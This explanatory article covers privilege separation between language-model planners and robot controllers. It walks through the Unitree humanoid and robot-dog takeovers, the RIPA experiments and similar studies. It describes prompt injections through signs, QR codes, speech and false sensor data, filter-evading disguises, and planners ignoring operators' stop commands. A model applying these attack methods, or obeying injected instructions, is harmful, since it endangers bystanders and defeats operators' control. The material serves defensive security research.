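# Privilege separation between language-model planners and robot controllers

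## Language models as robot planners, and what separating privileges means

Privilege separation means building a computer system so that the part attackers can most easily reach has little authority. Operating systems and web browsers have used it for decades. It now matters in robotics because many robots use a large language model, the planner, to turn a request in ordinary words into a series of steps. Separate software, the controller, turns each step into motion of wheels, joints or valves.

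The planner takes in speech, text and images from sources the robot's owner does not control, so a stranger may end up choosing the commands it issues. On a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, a spoken sentence opened the way to full control of the robot's computer. Designers who use privilege separation assume that an attacker may take over the planner, and try to limit what the attacker can then do. They usually add a gate, a check outside the planner that every command must pass before it reaches the controller.

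### From a sentence to a motor

A hospital robot might receive the request "bring the medicine to the nurse". *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides such a robot into modules for planning, translation and execution, with a feedback loop that returns the observed result to the planner. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of a wheeled robot that works with a nearby server and a language model in the cloud.

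On that map, the request first reaches a user interface where the operator has logged in. A prompt builder then combines the request with a description of what the cameras show, a record of earlier steps, and written safety rules. The planner receives all of this as one input. It might answer with four steps: drive to the pharmacy, pick up the tray, drive to the nurses' station, and hand the tray over.

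The plan must then be translated into something a machine can run. In many robots, each step becomes a tool call, which names one skill from a fixed list and fills in the values, such as "drive" and a destination. In others, the model writes a program. Code as Policies, one of the systems that Huang and colleagues discuss, generates executable Python. The choice matters for security because a tool call can request only what is on the list, while a program can attempt anything available to the process that runs it, unless that process is confined.

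The command then travels to the robot's other software, very often through ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS 2 is mainly a message system that connects the separate programs, or nodes, of a robot. The project's own guide, ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)*, describes three kinds of connection:

- A topic carries a continuous one-way stream, such as camera images or the robot's position. Any number of nodes can publish to the same topic and any number can subscribe. The sender gets no result back and cannot cancel.
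- A service is a short exchange of one request and one response, for instance to look up a robot's configuration.
- An action is a long-running task. One node sends a goal, receives feedback along the way, can cancel, and gets a result at the end.

The drive to the pharmacy would normally be an action. ROS 2's *Actions* gives almost the same example, traveling to a waypoint, which may take seconds or minutes. The navigation software works out a route around the beds, and the controller turns the route into wheel speeds and motor currents. But wheel speeds are commonly sent on a topic, so a planner that can publish to that topic as well as send navigation goals can bypass the navigation software's obstacle avoidance.

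The layers run at very different speeds. A language model typically takes seconds to produce one turn, and longer if it reasons at length, whereas motor control loops commonly repeat every few milliseconds. At one metre per second, the robot travels three metres during a three-second turn and five millimetres during a five-millisecond control cycle. The planner therefore cannot brake in time for a child who steps into the corridor, so the controller must do so without the planner's help. A gate that checks a whole plan can take a second or two, but one that checks wheel speeds must respond within the control cycle, so it cannot call a large model each time.

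### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the planner's problem the "confused deputy", after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. To collect usage statistics, the staff had the compiler write to a file in a system directory and gave it permission to write any file there. Customers could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output.

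The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler passed that name to the operating system. Because the compiler had a licence to write to that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could reject any file name in the system directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and more would be added. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators. The underlying fault was that the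 compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not keep them apart. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Suppose a visitor who has no right to direct the hospital robot tapes up a sign in a corridor, telling it to take the medicine to a different room. The camera captures the sign, image-processing software turns it into a line of the scene description, and the planner returns a plan to go to that room. The controller carries out the plan because it comes from the planner, which is allowed to send the robot to any room. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user.

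Tymshare's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could in principle give each the right authority. A language model has no such separation, which makes the robot's case worse in this respect. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. The article calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". It advises designers to assume an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools, and to place fixed, non-AI limits on those tools.

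David C also relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is workable for an email assistant, but a robot's camera almost always has something in view that a stranger could have altered. Taken literally, the rule would remove the hospital robot's permission to move as soon as it entered the corridor. Robot designs generally have to leave the planner some authority while it reads untrusted material, so the design task is to limit that authority.

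### Capabilities and ambient authority

The compiler's licence was what Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix file system, where a program opens a file without presenting a credential for that particular request. A planner with a standing connection to every skill of its robot also has ambient authority. It has permission to open the medicine cabinet even when its current job doesn't involve medicine.

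The main alternative is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to access the object it names. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966, in an operating system design that Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* describes in detail. Each process in their design had a list of capabilities, each of which named an object and its permitted uses, such as reading without writing. A process could create a subordinate process, which began with an empty list. The parent could copy to it only capabilities that the parent held, and could later remove them.

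That last arrangement suits a planner rather well. The planner would start with no permissions, and for this errand trusted software would grant it permission to drive to the pharmacy, lift one tray and drive to the nurses' station.

In Hardy's remedy, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. The capability both identifies the file and authorises the write. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over, and can't get the compiler to write to it just by naming it.

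Not all of this applies to robots. Tymshare's compiler did what its programmers meant it to do, and capabilities would have let them state which authority each write should use. Someone designing against a hostile planner assumes that an attacker chooses its every output. Such a planner will present whichever ticket suits the attacker, so stating intentions no longer helps. The planner still cannot use a ticket it does not hold, so the tickets have to be narrow. Permission to drive to the nurses' station, below walking pace, within the next ten minutes, restricts an attacker much more than permission to drive anywhere in the building. Miller and colleagues state this principle of least privilege as operating with the minimal set of privileges that a task needs.

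They also explain that an owner can withdraw a capability after another program holds it, contrary to a common belief. The owner can give the program access to a forwarder, which passes messages on to the real resource, and keep a separate switch that turns the forwarder off. The program then still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the resource. On a robot, the operator could cut off new navigation goals this way, but turning off the forwarder does not by itself stop a movement already under way.

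Complete mediation means that every access passes a check. A gate in front of the navigation action does not achieve this if the planner can still publish to the wheel-speed topic. The trusted computing base, according to NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry, is all the hardware, firmware and software protections that together enforce a security policy. A fault anywhere in it can void the guarantee, so designers try to keep it small. For the hospital robot, it includes the gate, the operating system the gate runs on, the controller, whatever protects the link between gate and controller, and the cameras if the gate relies on them.

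### Three routes to a hostile planner

Huang and colleagues sort attacks on the planner into jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors.

In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. This is harder with a robot than with a chatbot because the model's commands must exist in the robot's interface and make physical sense. RoboPAIR, an automated attack, uses an additional language model to check that the commands fit the interface. Another automated attack, POEX, trains an evaluator to judge whether the plan is logical and feasible. The survey also reports that a study called BadRobot found that a model may refuse a request in words and still issue the commands for it. A monitor that read only the conversation would miss those commands.

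In prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to be the user. The attacker's instructions can arrive through a camera, microphone, document or sensor feed while the user's own request is ordinary.

An attacker plants a backdoor in advance by tampering with the model's training, a component it depends on, or the worked examples in its prompt. The robot then behaves normally until a trigger appears. In TrojanRobot, the attacker tampers with a vision-language model that sits between planning and perception, and the trigger is an everyday object in view. Another attack in the survey works only when a phrase and a visual cue appear together, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing.

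Huang and colleagues conclude that no single defence can cover all three. They recommend runtime checks on plans against jailbreaks, audits of training data and suppliers against backdoors, and input filtering against injections. As advice on keeping attackers out of the planner this is sound. A gate does a different job, further down. Write A(m, s) for the set of commands that the gate lets through on mission m when the robot and its surroundings are in state s, and H(a, s) for the harm that command a does in that state. If the gate works, the harm from any single command is at most

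max H(a, s), taken over all a in A(m, s).

This expression does not depend on why the planner produced a, so the bound is the same for a jailbreak, a taped-up sign, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake, and the gate need not distinguish between them. Nagaraja and colleagues leave poisoned training data out of their analysis, but they treat the model as an "untrusted advisor" whose output is never assumed safe, so a gate built on their assumption would also cover a poisoned model.

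The bound has two weaknesses. First, it applies to one command at a time, and a series of acceptable commands can add up to an unacceptable result, so a gate may need to keep a record of the commands it has already allowed. Second, the route of the attack matters again if the attack also reaches the gate. A user who jailbreaks the planner and can also edit the permissions will widen them, and a doctored camera image may give the gate wrong positions if the gate relies on the same camera.

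### Where untrusted data crosses into the robot

Threat modelling is a way to find these routes on a particular robot. Nagaraja and colleagues draw a data flow diagram of their robot and mark two trust boundaries, one around the local server and one around the robot. They then check each of the six places where data crosses a boundary against STRIDE, a standard checklist covering spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They count the cloud model's own calls to outside services as part of the fourth crossing, although those calls never touch the local server directly.

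| Crossing | What passes | One possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Requests in, status reports out | Hijack an operator's session |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts out, plans back | Swap a safe plan for a harmful one on the network |
| External camera to server | Video | Show the camera text that the planner treats as an instruction |
| Outside services | Maps, weather, reference data | Plant instructions in an answer |
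| Server and robot | Commands out, sensor readings back | Alter a command, or replay an old one that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Motion out, observations in | Forge GPS signals or put up deceptive signs |

The analysis then traces three attacks from the point of entry to the robot's movement. The first begins with a malicious request from an operator. The second begins with text or an altered image in front of the external camera, and image-processing software converts it into words for the planner. In the third, the cloud model calls a compromised outside service during its turn, and the local server has no record of the call. Any of the three could also leave text in the robot's stored memory, and the prompt builder would add that text to prompts for later jobs, after the attacker had gone.

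In the modelled system, no component between the user interface and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. The interface checks only the form of a request, and the server dispatches any well-formed plan. The server has no safety check to determine whether an action is physically acceptable, whoever requested it, so it does not test whether speeds and waypoints stay within safe limits. It also has no authorization check to determine whether the operator permitted the action, so it does not test whether a skill belongs to the current mission. If the operator asks for medicine to be taken to a nurse, a robot that carries it gently to the loading dock would fail only the authorization check, while one that races through a crowded ward to the right nurse would fail only the safety check. Safety checks also need current information about the surroundings because, as Huang and colleagues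 observe, moving forward is fine in open space but disastrous near a cliff edge.

Nagaraja and colleagues did this analysis on paper, and they name validation on a physical robot as a next step. The checks are missing from the architecture they drew, so their work cannot show how many commercial robots lack them. The support for the three attacks is also uneven. For the malicious request, they cite RoboPAIR and BadRobot, which produced harmful actions on robots. For the camera and the outside service, they cite attacks on language models and infer the rest of the path to the motors.

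The diagram does help show where to put a gate. All three attacks pass over the link from server to robot, so a gate there would receive every harmful command. If the gate were on the server's side of the link, someone could still alter commands in transit. That is a reason to put it on the robot, or to have the robot verify that each command came through the gate unchanged. Running the language model on the robot removes the network attacks on prompts and plans, but it also puts the planner and controller inside one trust boundary. Software or a second processor then has to separate them.

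### Four questions for any design

Designs for separating planner from controller differ a great deal in their machinery, and the same four questions serve to compare them.

1. What can the planner command? The answer may be a handful of named destinations, a range of speeds, or any program that the robot's computer will run. It should include side routes such as an open topic.
2. Who sets the limit? It could be the manufacturer, an operator who signs a mission that the planner cannot change, or another language model that writes rules for each job. If the planner can influence the limit, an attacker who holds the planner can too.
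3. What must the gate itself trust? Most gates depend on something besides their own code, such as a map, a clock, a camera or a cryptographic key. Some depend on a second language model, and Huang and colleagues warn that oversight of this kind leans heavily on the alignment of the same model family.
4. What harm remains inside the limit? A hostile planner allowed only to carry one tray from the pharmacy to the nurses' station can still arrive an hour late, or park across a fire door on the way.

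## Unitree's humanoid: from a spoken sentence to full control of its computer

In late 2025, anyone within earshot of a Unitree G1 humanoid could run programs of their choice on its computer by saying the right sentence. The G1's built-in agent passes what people say to a language model and turns the reply into actions, so the agent and its model are the robot's planner. Three researchers at DARKNAVY, a security firm with offices in Singapore and Shanghai, found a sentence that gave them this access, which goes well beyond control of the robot's movements.

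Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu first showed the attack at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), they took over an internet-connected Unitree humanoid by voice alone, then used it to take over a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. On command, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. The article attributes the spread to NFC, a radio link with a range of a few centimetres. This is probably a mistake for Bluetooth, since the researchers' summary of their work lists Bluetooth among the channels they broke into and does not mention NFC.

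That summary accompanies a talk on 28 December 2025 at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao described how a single sentence, spoken or typed, got past the agent's restrictions and let them run commands as root, the Linux administrator account, which can change any file and stop any program. Root access gave them live video from the robot's camera and the use of its speaker. A separate flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them reach any G1 connected to the internet, so an attacker no longer had to be in the room. The researchers put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000, according to *39C3*, heise online's report on the talk.

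An attacker who takes over the robot can also control its motors. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a takeover that Qu demonstrated to a journalist. After about a minute, the light on the humanoid's head turned from blue to red. The robot stopped responding to its handheld remote and rushed at the journalist, swinging its fist. Xuangan Xiao explained that the attacker first gains remote control, then bypasses the official remote and drives the motors directly.

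### What the agent could reach

A language model only produces text, so some program on the G1 must have passed that text to the operating system with root privileges. Neither heise online nor the talk's abstract identifies that program. The agent may have run as root and had access to a shell, the program that carries out typed system commands. Or it may have had fewer permissions and passed the text to another service that ran as root. The abstract describes a "pivot" from the agent to root, which hints at a separate service but doesn't confirm one.

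Later work showed that an attacker could gain root through the chat service on the G1 EDU, a version used in laboratories and universities. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed the flaw in August 2026. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the service accepts uploaded "knowledge" files and barely checks their names, so an attacker can make it write a file anywhere on the robot's disk. That includes a folder of scripts that another service, bashrunner, runs as root, so the attacker can choose what runs with root's authority. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. DARKNAVY may have taken a different path on earlier firmware.

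The chat service was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, and the spoken attack also used a confused deputy. A visitor has no account on the robot and no right to run programs on it, but the agent, or the service behind it, always had root authority, even when the request was to wave. This ambient authority far exceeded the access needed to move an arm or answer a question through a speaker.

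An attacker with root can also edit or switch off any gate that runs on the same computer. The set of permitted commands, A(m, s), then grows to include everything the motors can do. DARKNAVY demonstrated this on the G1 Air, a cheaper version on which Unitree disables some movements in software. Xiao's team spent two weeks working through the protected control program, which hid its logic behind about 80 custom instructions, and then altered it. They unlocked the disabled movements and made a robot punch a dummy when it heard a codeword. Laflamme warns that an intruder could similarly turn off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms.

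### Which separation would have contained the sentence

Typed motion commands would have done the most to limit the attack. These are tool calls with fixed fields and a set range for each value, for example walking forward at 0.3 metres per second for two seconds. Separate software rejects everything else. No field accepts a system command, so an attacker who chose every word of the model's output could still only make the robot perform listed skills. The robot could walk into someone, or throw a punch if punching were on the list. But the attacker could not use the planner to copy the camera's video, install software that survives a restart, or take over another robot.

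Removing the shell blocks the same path at the point where commands run. The model's output can't become a system command if the agent has no function that starts a shell and can't call any service that runs text as a program. The second condition is easy to miss. On the G1 EDU, the chat service didn't need its own shell because bashrunner supplied one.

The most familiar measure is to run the agent under an unprivileged account, which cannot change system files. On a Unitree robot, this might have achieved little by itself. Programs on these robots exchange messages through DDS, a standard that ROS 2 also commonly uses. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) showed that a sender with no credentials could use DDS to run code as root on the Go2, Unitree's robot dog. An attacker who controlled an unprivileged agent could have gained root the same way, unless the agent's access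 to DDS was also restricted. ROS 2 has optional access controls for this.

### Ways in that bypass the planner

None of these measures would have stopped the attack that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025, three months before the Hamburg talk. Unitree's robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker could replace the network name and password with system commands, which the robot would run as root. The flaw, CVE-2025-35027, affected the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share firmware according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Encryption did not keep strangers out because every unit had the same keys, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), and Makris had already published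 them. An infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help.

The flaw also matters for typed commands. The Wi-Fi settings form has only two fields, but both accept free text, and downstream software treated that text as a program. A form protects the controller only if every field has a limited set of values or if nothing downstream treats the fields' contents as a program.

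DARKNAVY found another way in through the G1's handheld remote, which uses LoRa radio. The link was unencrypted and protected only by a two-byte value, which has 65,536 possibilities, few enough for the team to try in turn. An attacker who finds the value can control the robot's movements as the operator would, without needing root access or using the planner.

In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed a second attack on the G1 EDU, CVE-2026-76640, which also began over Bluetooth. This one required a key specific to each robot, which the robot sent only in encrypted form. Unitree's cloud service decrypted the key for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. The service was also a confused deputy, since it used Unitree's private key for people with no right to the result. A memory error in the Bluetooth software then gave Laflamme root. He also had one robot attack another, but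 he tested this with only two robots in one room.

His attack on the chat service went through the planner's own software without involving the model. An attacker on the same network could carry it out without logging in or persuading the model, so a better-trained model or a prompt filter would not have stopped it.

Both of Laflamme's attacks gained root on the computer that runs the robot's movement, which *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls the Locomotion PC. A gate on that computer would have been compromised too. A boundary at the planner therefore protects the motors only if Bluetooth, the remote's radio, the cloud service and the local network cannot bypass it to reach the controller. Their commands can pass through the same gate as the planner's, but the gate and controller also need protection from the software that handles these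 connections, for instance by running on a separate computer or in an isolated partition.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain, so a long list of published flaws does not show that they are less secure than competitors' robots. The problem seems to be common. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a public database that opened in December 2026 holds 255 records of flaws specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without logging in or relying on any action by the user.

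### What Unitree has fixed

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon distribute them. Unitree handled Laflamme's report much better a year later, repairing the cloud ownership check within about two months and paying him a bounty of at least $5,000.

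| Way in | Who could use it | Reported state of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to the G1's agent | Anyone in earshot, or online through the cloud flaw | heise online mentions no fix |
| G1 remote-control radio | Anyone in radio range | Unitree says only the next hardware generation can fix it |
| Bluetooth set-up, 2025 | Anyone in Bluetooth range | Unitree announced fixes in September 2025 |
| Bluetooth set-up, G1 EDU, 2026 | Anyone in Bluetooth range with a Unitree account | Cloud check added in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack |
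| Chat service, G1 EDU, 2026 | Anyone on the same network | Firmware 1.5.5.0 may fix it |

Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026, but Laflamme has not checked it himself. His Bluetooth attack used the chat flaw to find where a program sat in memory, so fixing either flaw could stop that attack while leaving the other flaw open. The Hacker News noted in August that even after the cloud repair, someone who already held a robot's key could still use it.

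These repairs fixed individual flaws, but the Bluetooth set-up software kept its root privileges. It ran an attacker's commands as root in 2025, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the same problem on firmware as late as 1.5.2. If the software had few privileges, the next mistake in it would do much less damage. More mistakes are likely. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw that lets attackers run system commands, this time on the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10.

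### A robot dog at Black Hat

An attacker can make a robot behave dangerously without root access or any of these software flaws. A team called BT6 demonstrated this on a Go2 at Black Hat USA, a security conference, in August 2026. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes the tests. The planner was Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER, versions 1.6 and 2.0. BT6 used only the robot's microphone and camera, and did not steal credentials or change the firmware.

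In one test, people spoke phrases near the robot, and BT6 compared its actions before, during and after. The planner treated the phrases as part of its context and could choose more aggressive behaviour. In another test, BT6 showed the robot's camera a QR code containing an instruction to run at a person wearing black shoes and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. Antipov's headline describes the robot attacking a person, but his text does not describe it reaching anyone.

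BT6 also describe cases in which earlier input makes a robot ignore or delay the operator's later commands. The planner in such a robot may not respond when the operator tells it to stop, so a stop command needs a path to the controller that bypasses the model.

Typed motion commands would have contained DARKNAVY's spoken attack, but they offer little protection here. Running and jumping are ordinary skills for a robot dog, so a well-formed request for them would pass. Checking the circumstances would help. A safety check could stop the robot from running at a person, and an authorization check could block a chase that was not part of its mission. The list of skills also needs pruning. BT6 found a skill named attack_people() in the Go2's firmware and a separate command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A planner has no obvious need for either, though the name alone does not show what attack_people()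 does.

The team found more conventional problems in the firmware, including ways around Unitree's earlier patches. They also found a way to tamper with the part of storage that the robot uses for a factory reset, so a reset might not remove an intruder.

The demonstration covers one type of robot and two versions of one model. Antipov gives no number of trials or success rate, and he does not describe the software that connected Google's model to the robot and determined which skills the model could request. The tests therefore do not show how often such an attack works, or whether the agent Unitree supplies would respond the same way. The underlying weakness is much more general, since David C describes it in language models as a class.

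## False signs, sounds and sensor reports: the RIPA experiments on ROS 2 robots

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, measured how often attacks like those at Black Hat succeed on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that runs ROS 2. The planner was ordered to drive to zone A and replied with a label for zone A or zone B. Ordinary code then turned the label into wheel speeds. An attack through text or speech counted as a success if the robot drove to zone B.

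### Text, speech and obstacle data

Text on a box label can reach the planner when the camera photographs the label and optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image into words. Dorzhiev tried three kinds of injected text on five language models, with 100 runs for each combination. One kind plainly told the planner to drop its earlier order, another imitated a system message, and the third used markers like those that set off instructions in a model's input.

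| Model | Plain override | Imitation system message | Instruction markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n, about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The larger Llama model followed every injection, while the smaller one ignored all the plain overrides. The study tested only one model per size, so it can't show a trend, and none of the five models is among the strongest of 2026. The 61% success rate also needs some care, because in about 15 of those 100 runs the model's reply came too late and Dorzhiev counted the attack as failed. In an earlier trial of only five runs, the rate was 100%.

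These rates measure what a model does once it receives the text. In a separate check, the OCR software read the wording in all five test images, including a blurred one, but the images were clean and computer-made. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested physical signs in *CHAI*. They searched for the most effective words and colours, then showed printed signs to a robotic vehicle. With a GPT model making the decisions, the vehicle chose what the attacker wanted in about 88% of trials, compared with 4% when there was no sign.

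To test speech, Dorzhiev generated audio of the same three injections and transcribed it with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. DeepSeek, the only model in this test, followed the first two injections in all 30 runs and the third in 29, with the one failure due to another late reply. Whisper garbled the instruction markers beyond recognition, but the planner still acted on the words around them, so stripping special formatting from the transcript would not have helped.

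The remaining channel was the robot's laser scanner, which measures distances in 360 directions and carries no words. One program groups these distances into eight sectors and describes each as clear or close. Another puts the description into the planner's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Dorzhiev published fabricated scans ten times a second on the ROS 2 topic for the scanner's readings. A false obstacle ahead made the robot turn left in 30 of 30 runs. The robot stopped in 30 of 30 runs with false obstacles on every side, and also in 30 of 30 with false obstacles in seven sectors and the way ahead clear.

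This 100% is less striking than it looks because turning would have been correct if there had really been an obstacle ahead, and a conventional obstacle-avoidance program would probably have reacted to the same data in much the same way. Dorzhiev makes this point too, and takes the result as a sign that the planner never compares its sensor data with anything else. The attacker also needs access to the robot's message system. Without ROS 2's optional access controls, anyone who can publish false scans can also publish wheel speeds and drive the robot directly.

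The attack is concealed because the log shows a robot that stopped for an obstacle. A monitor that blocks wheel speeds the planner has not endorsed would let these through, because the planner endorsed them. In all three tests, the attacker faked obstacles rather than hiding real ones, which would be more dangerous.

### A filter on what the planner reads

Dorzhiev also built a filter that applies fixed rules to the text and speech channels. It blocks any text that names both zones, and sends text containing suspicious keywords or imitation system messages to a second language model for a verdict. All other text goes straight to the planner.

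No attack with a known pattern succeeded, and the filter raised no false alarms on 20 ordinary commands. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, at 95% confidence. Each of the 20 commands also named only one zone. The filter would block an order to carry a tray from zone A to zone B, because the order names two zones.

Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each 30 times. Of these 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) passed the filter and sent the robot to zone B. All 58 used one of two disguises, either a synonym missing from the keyword list or words broken into separate letters. Those two disguises succeeded in 58 of 60 attempts, so the 10.2% average understates what an informed attacker could do.

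Three more disguises passed the filter, but the planner did not follow them. In total, 5 of the 19 reached the planner, and a different planner might have obeyed more of them. The second model caught none of the five because it judges only text that the fixed rules have already flagged.

A filter of this kind has to recognise an attack in any phrasing and any language. A gate's task is much easier because it only has to recognise commands, and this robot has two destinations. If the gate is set to allow only zone A for the mission, it refuses commands to go to zone B, whatever input the planner has received. It would have stopped all 58 disguised attacks and the 1,253 that succeeded in 1,500 runs without a filter, and it wouldn't need updating for new wordings.

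In Dorzhiev's set-up, the legitimate order reached the planner through the same text input as the attack. Someone who could replace the label could write an ordinary order for zone B, with no injection, and neither the filter nor a gate that took its mission from the label would catch it. The operator's order therefore needs a separate route to the gate, or at least a provenance label, which records the source of a value.

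Some robots need text from strangers. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with signs, which a self-driving car must consider even though it cannot know in advance who might hold one up. They conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission. A filter examines only the words, so it has little basis for that judgement.

### False facts instead of false orders

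A filter that looks for instructions will also miss an attack that contains none. A planner's prompt often describes the robot's surroundings by listing objects, their positions, what the robot can do with them, and whether the last step worked. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when an attacker falsifies a few of these entries. The user's request, the model and the robot's software stay the same. The attacker may change only existing entries relevant to the attack, and may not add a command.

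They tested this with three models in three simulators, using only tasks that the robot completed without interference. They counted separately how often the plan served the attacker's goal and how often that goal was achieved in simulation. The figures below are averages over the three simulators.

| Model | Plan served the attacker | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 46% |
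| GPT-5.6-luna | 79% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97% | 48% |

About half the attacks failed between plan and result because an object was out of reach, a step was missing from the plan, or the simulator did not support an action. None of them failed because it was detected, and a more capable robot would probably carry out more of these plans, so these failures offer no lasting protection.

False facts also worked on a planner that rarely followed injected commands. In one household simulator, GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal in only about 7% of cases when the injected text was a command, but in 48% when the text used false facts to promote the same goal. In a setting of the same simulator where the full attack always misled the planner, the success rate fell to 12.5% when the false information did not suit the type of entry that carried it, and to 37.5% when the false entries contradicted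 one another.

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot instructed to walk a set route and return to its starting point. Given a false description, the robot left the route midway and walked towards a computer. The demonstration shows only that a false description can change the robot's movement. The robot sent no camera images to its planner, so the researchers wrote both the true and the false descriptions by hand. They assume that an attacker can alter the entries and do not show how. The simulator results likewise measure only how often the attack succeeds after the tampering.

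### One prompt for several robots

When one planner directs several robots, a sign in front of one camera can affect them all. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) tested this on LLaMAR, which puts every robot's observations into a single prompt and asks the model for one action per robot. In a simulated kitchen, the robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The researchers added text to one robot's observations that called for breaking a mug and an egg, as though the robot's camera had captured a notice.

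| Team | Robot whose observations contained the text | Effect on the other robots |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | Alice | Bob took part in the breakage in 5 of 5 runs |
| Alice, Bob | Bob | Alice never took part |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice | Bob and Charlie each took part in 3 of 5 runs |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Charlie | Neither Alice nor Bob took part |

The robots always appeared in the prompt in this order, and the effect spread only to robots later in the list. The researchers explain this by saying that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it encounters the text in Bob's observations. But in the design they describe, the model receives everyone's observations before it writes any action. The results would also fit a tendency to give extra jobs to robots later in the list, but the researchers did not swap the names or the order to test this. The numbers are also rough,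 because the experiments used five runs per condition and one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

An attack is hard to trace when it spreads from one robot to another. When the text was in Alice's observations, Alice attempted an average of 0.6 destructive actions per run and Bob attempted 2.0, so an operator who read the action log would have suspected Bob. Alice mostly carried on filling the fridge, and in three of the five runs the team finished its task and also did some of the damage. An operator who checked only the fridge in those runs would have noticed nothing wrong.

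The researchers then gave each robot its own call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. In a new comparison, Bob took part in three of five runs with the shared call and in none with separate calls. Alice still obeyed the text in its own observations. The robots also still shared a memory, though, and a more elaborate notice that presented the breakage as part of Bob's job entered that memory in all five runs. The notice appeared in Bob's stated reasoning in four runs. In one run, Bob broke the egg after the food was already in the fridge.

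Giving every robot its own planner doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested robots that coordinate by messaging one another. An attacker who talked to a single robot could compromise the whole team in as few as three rounds of messages.

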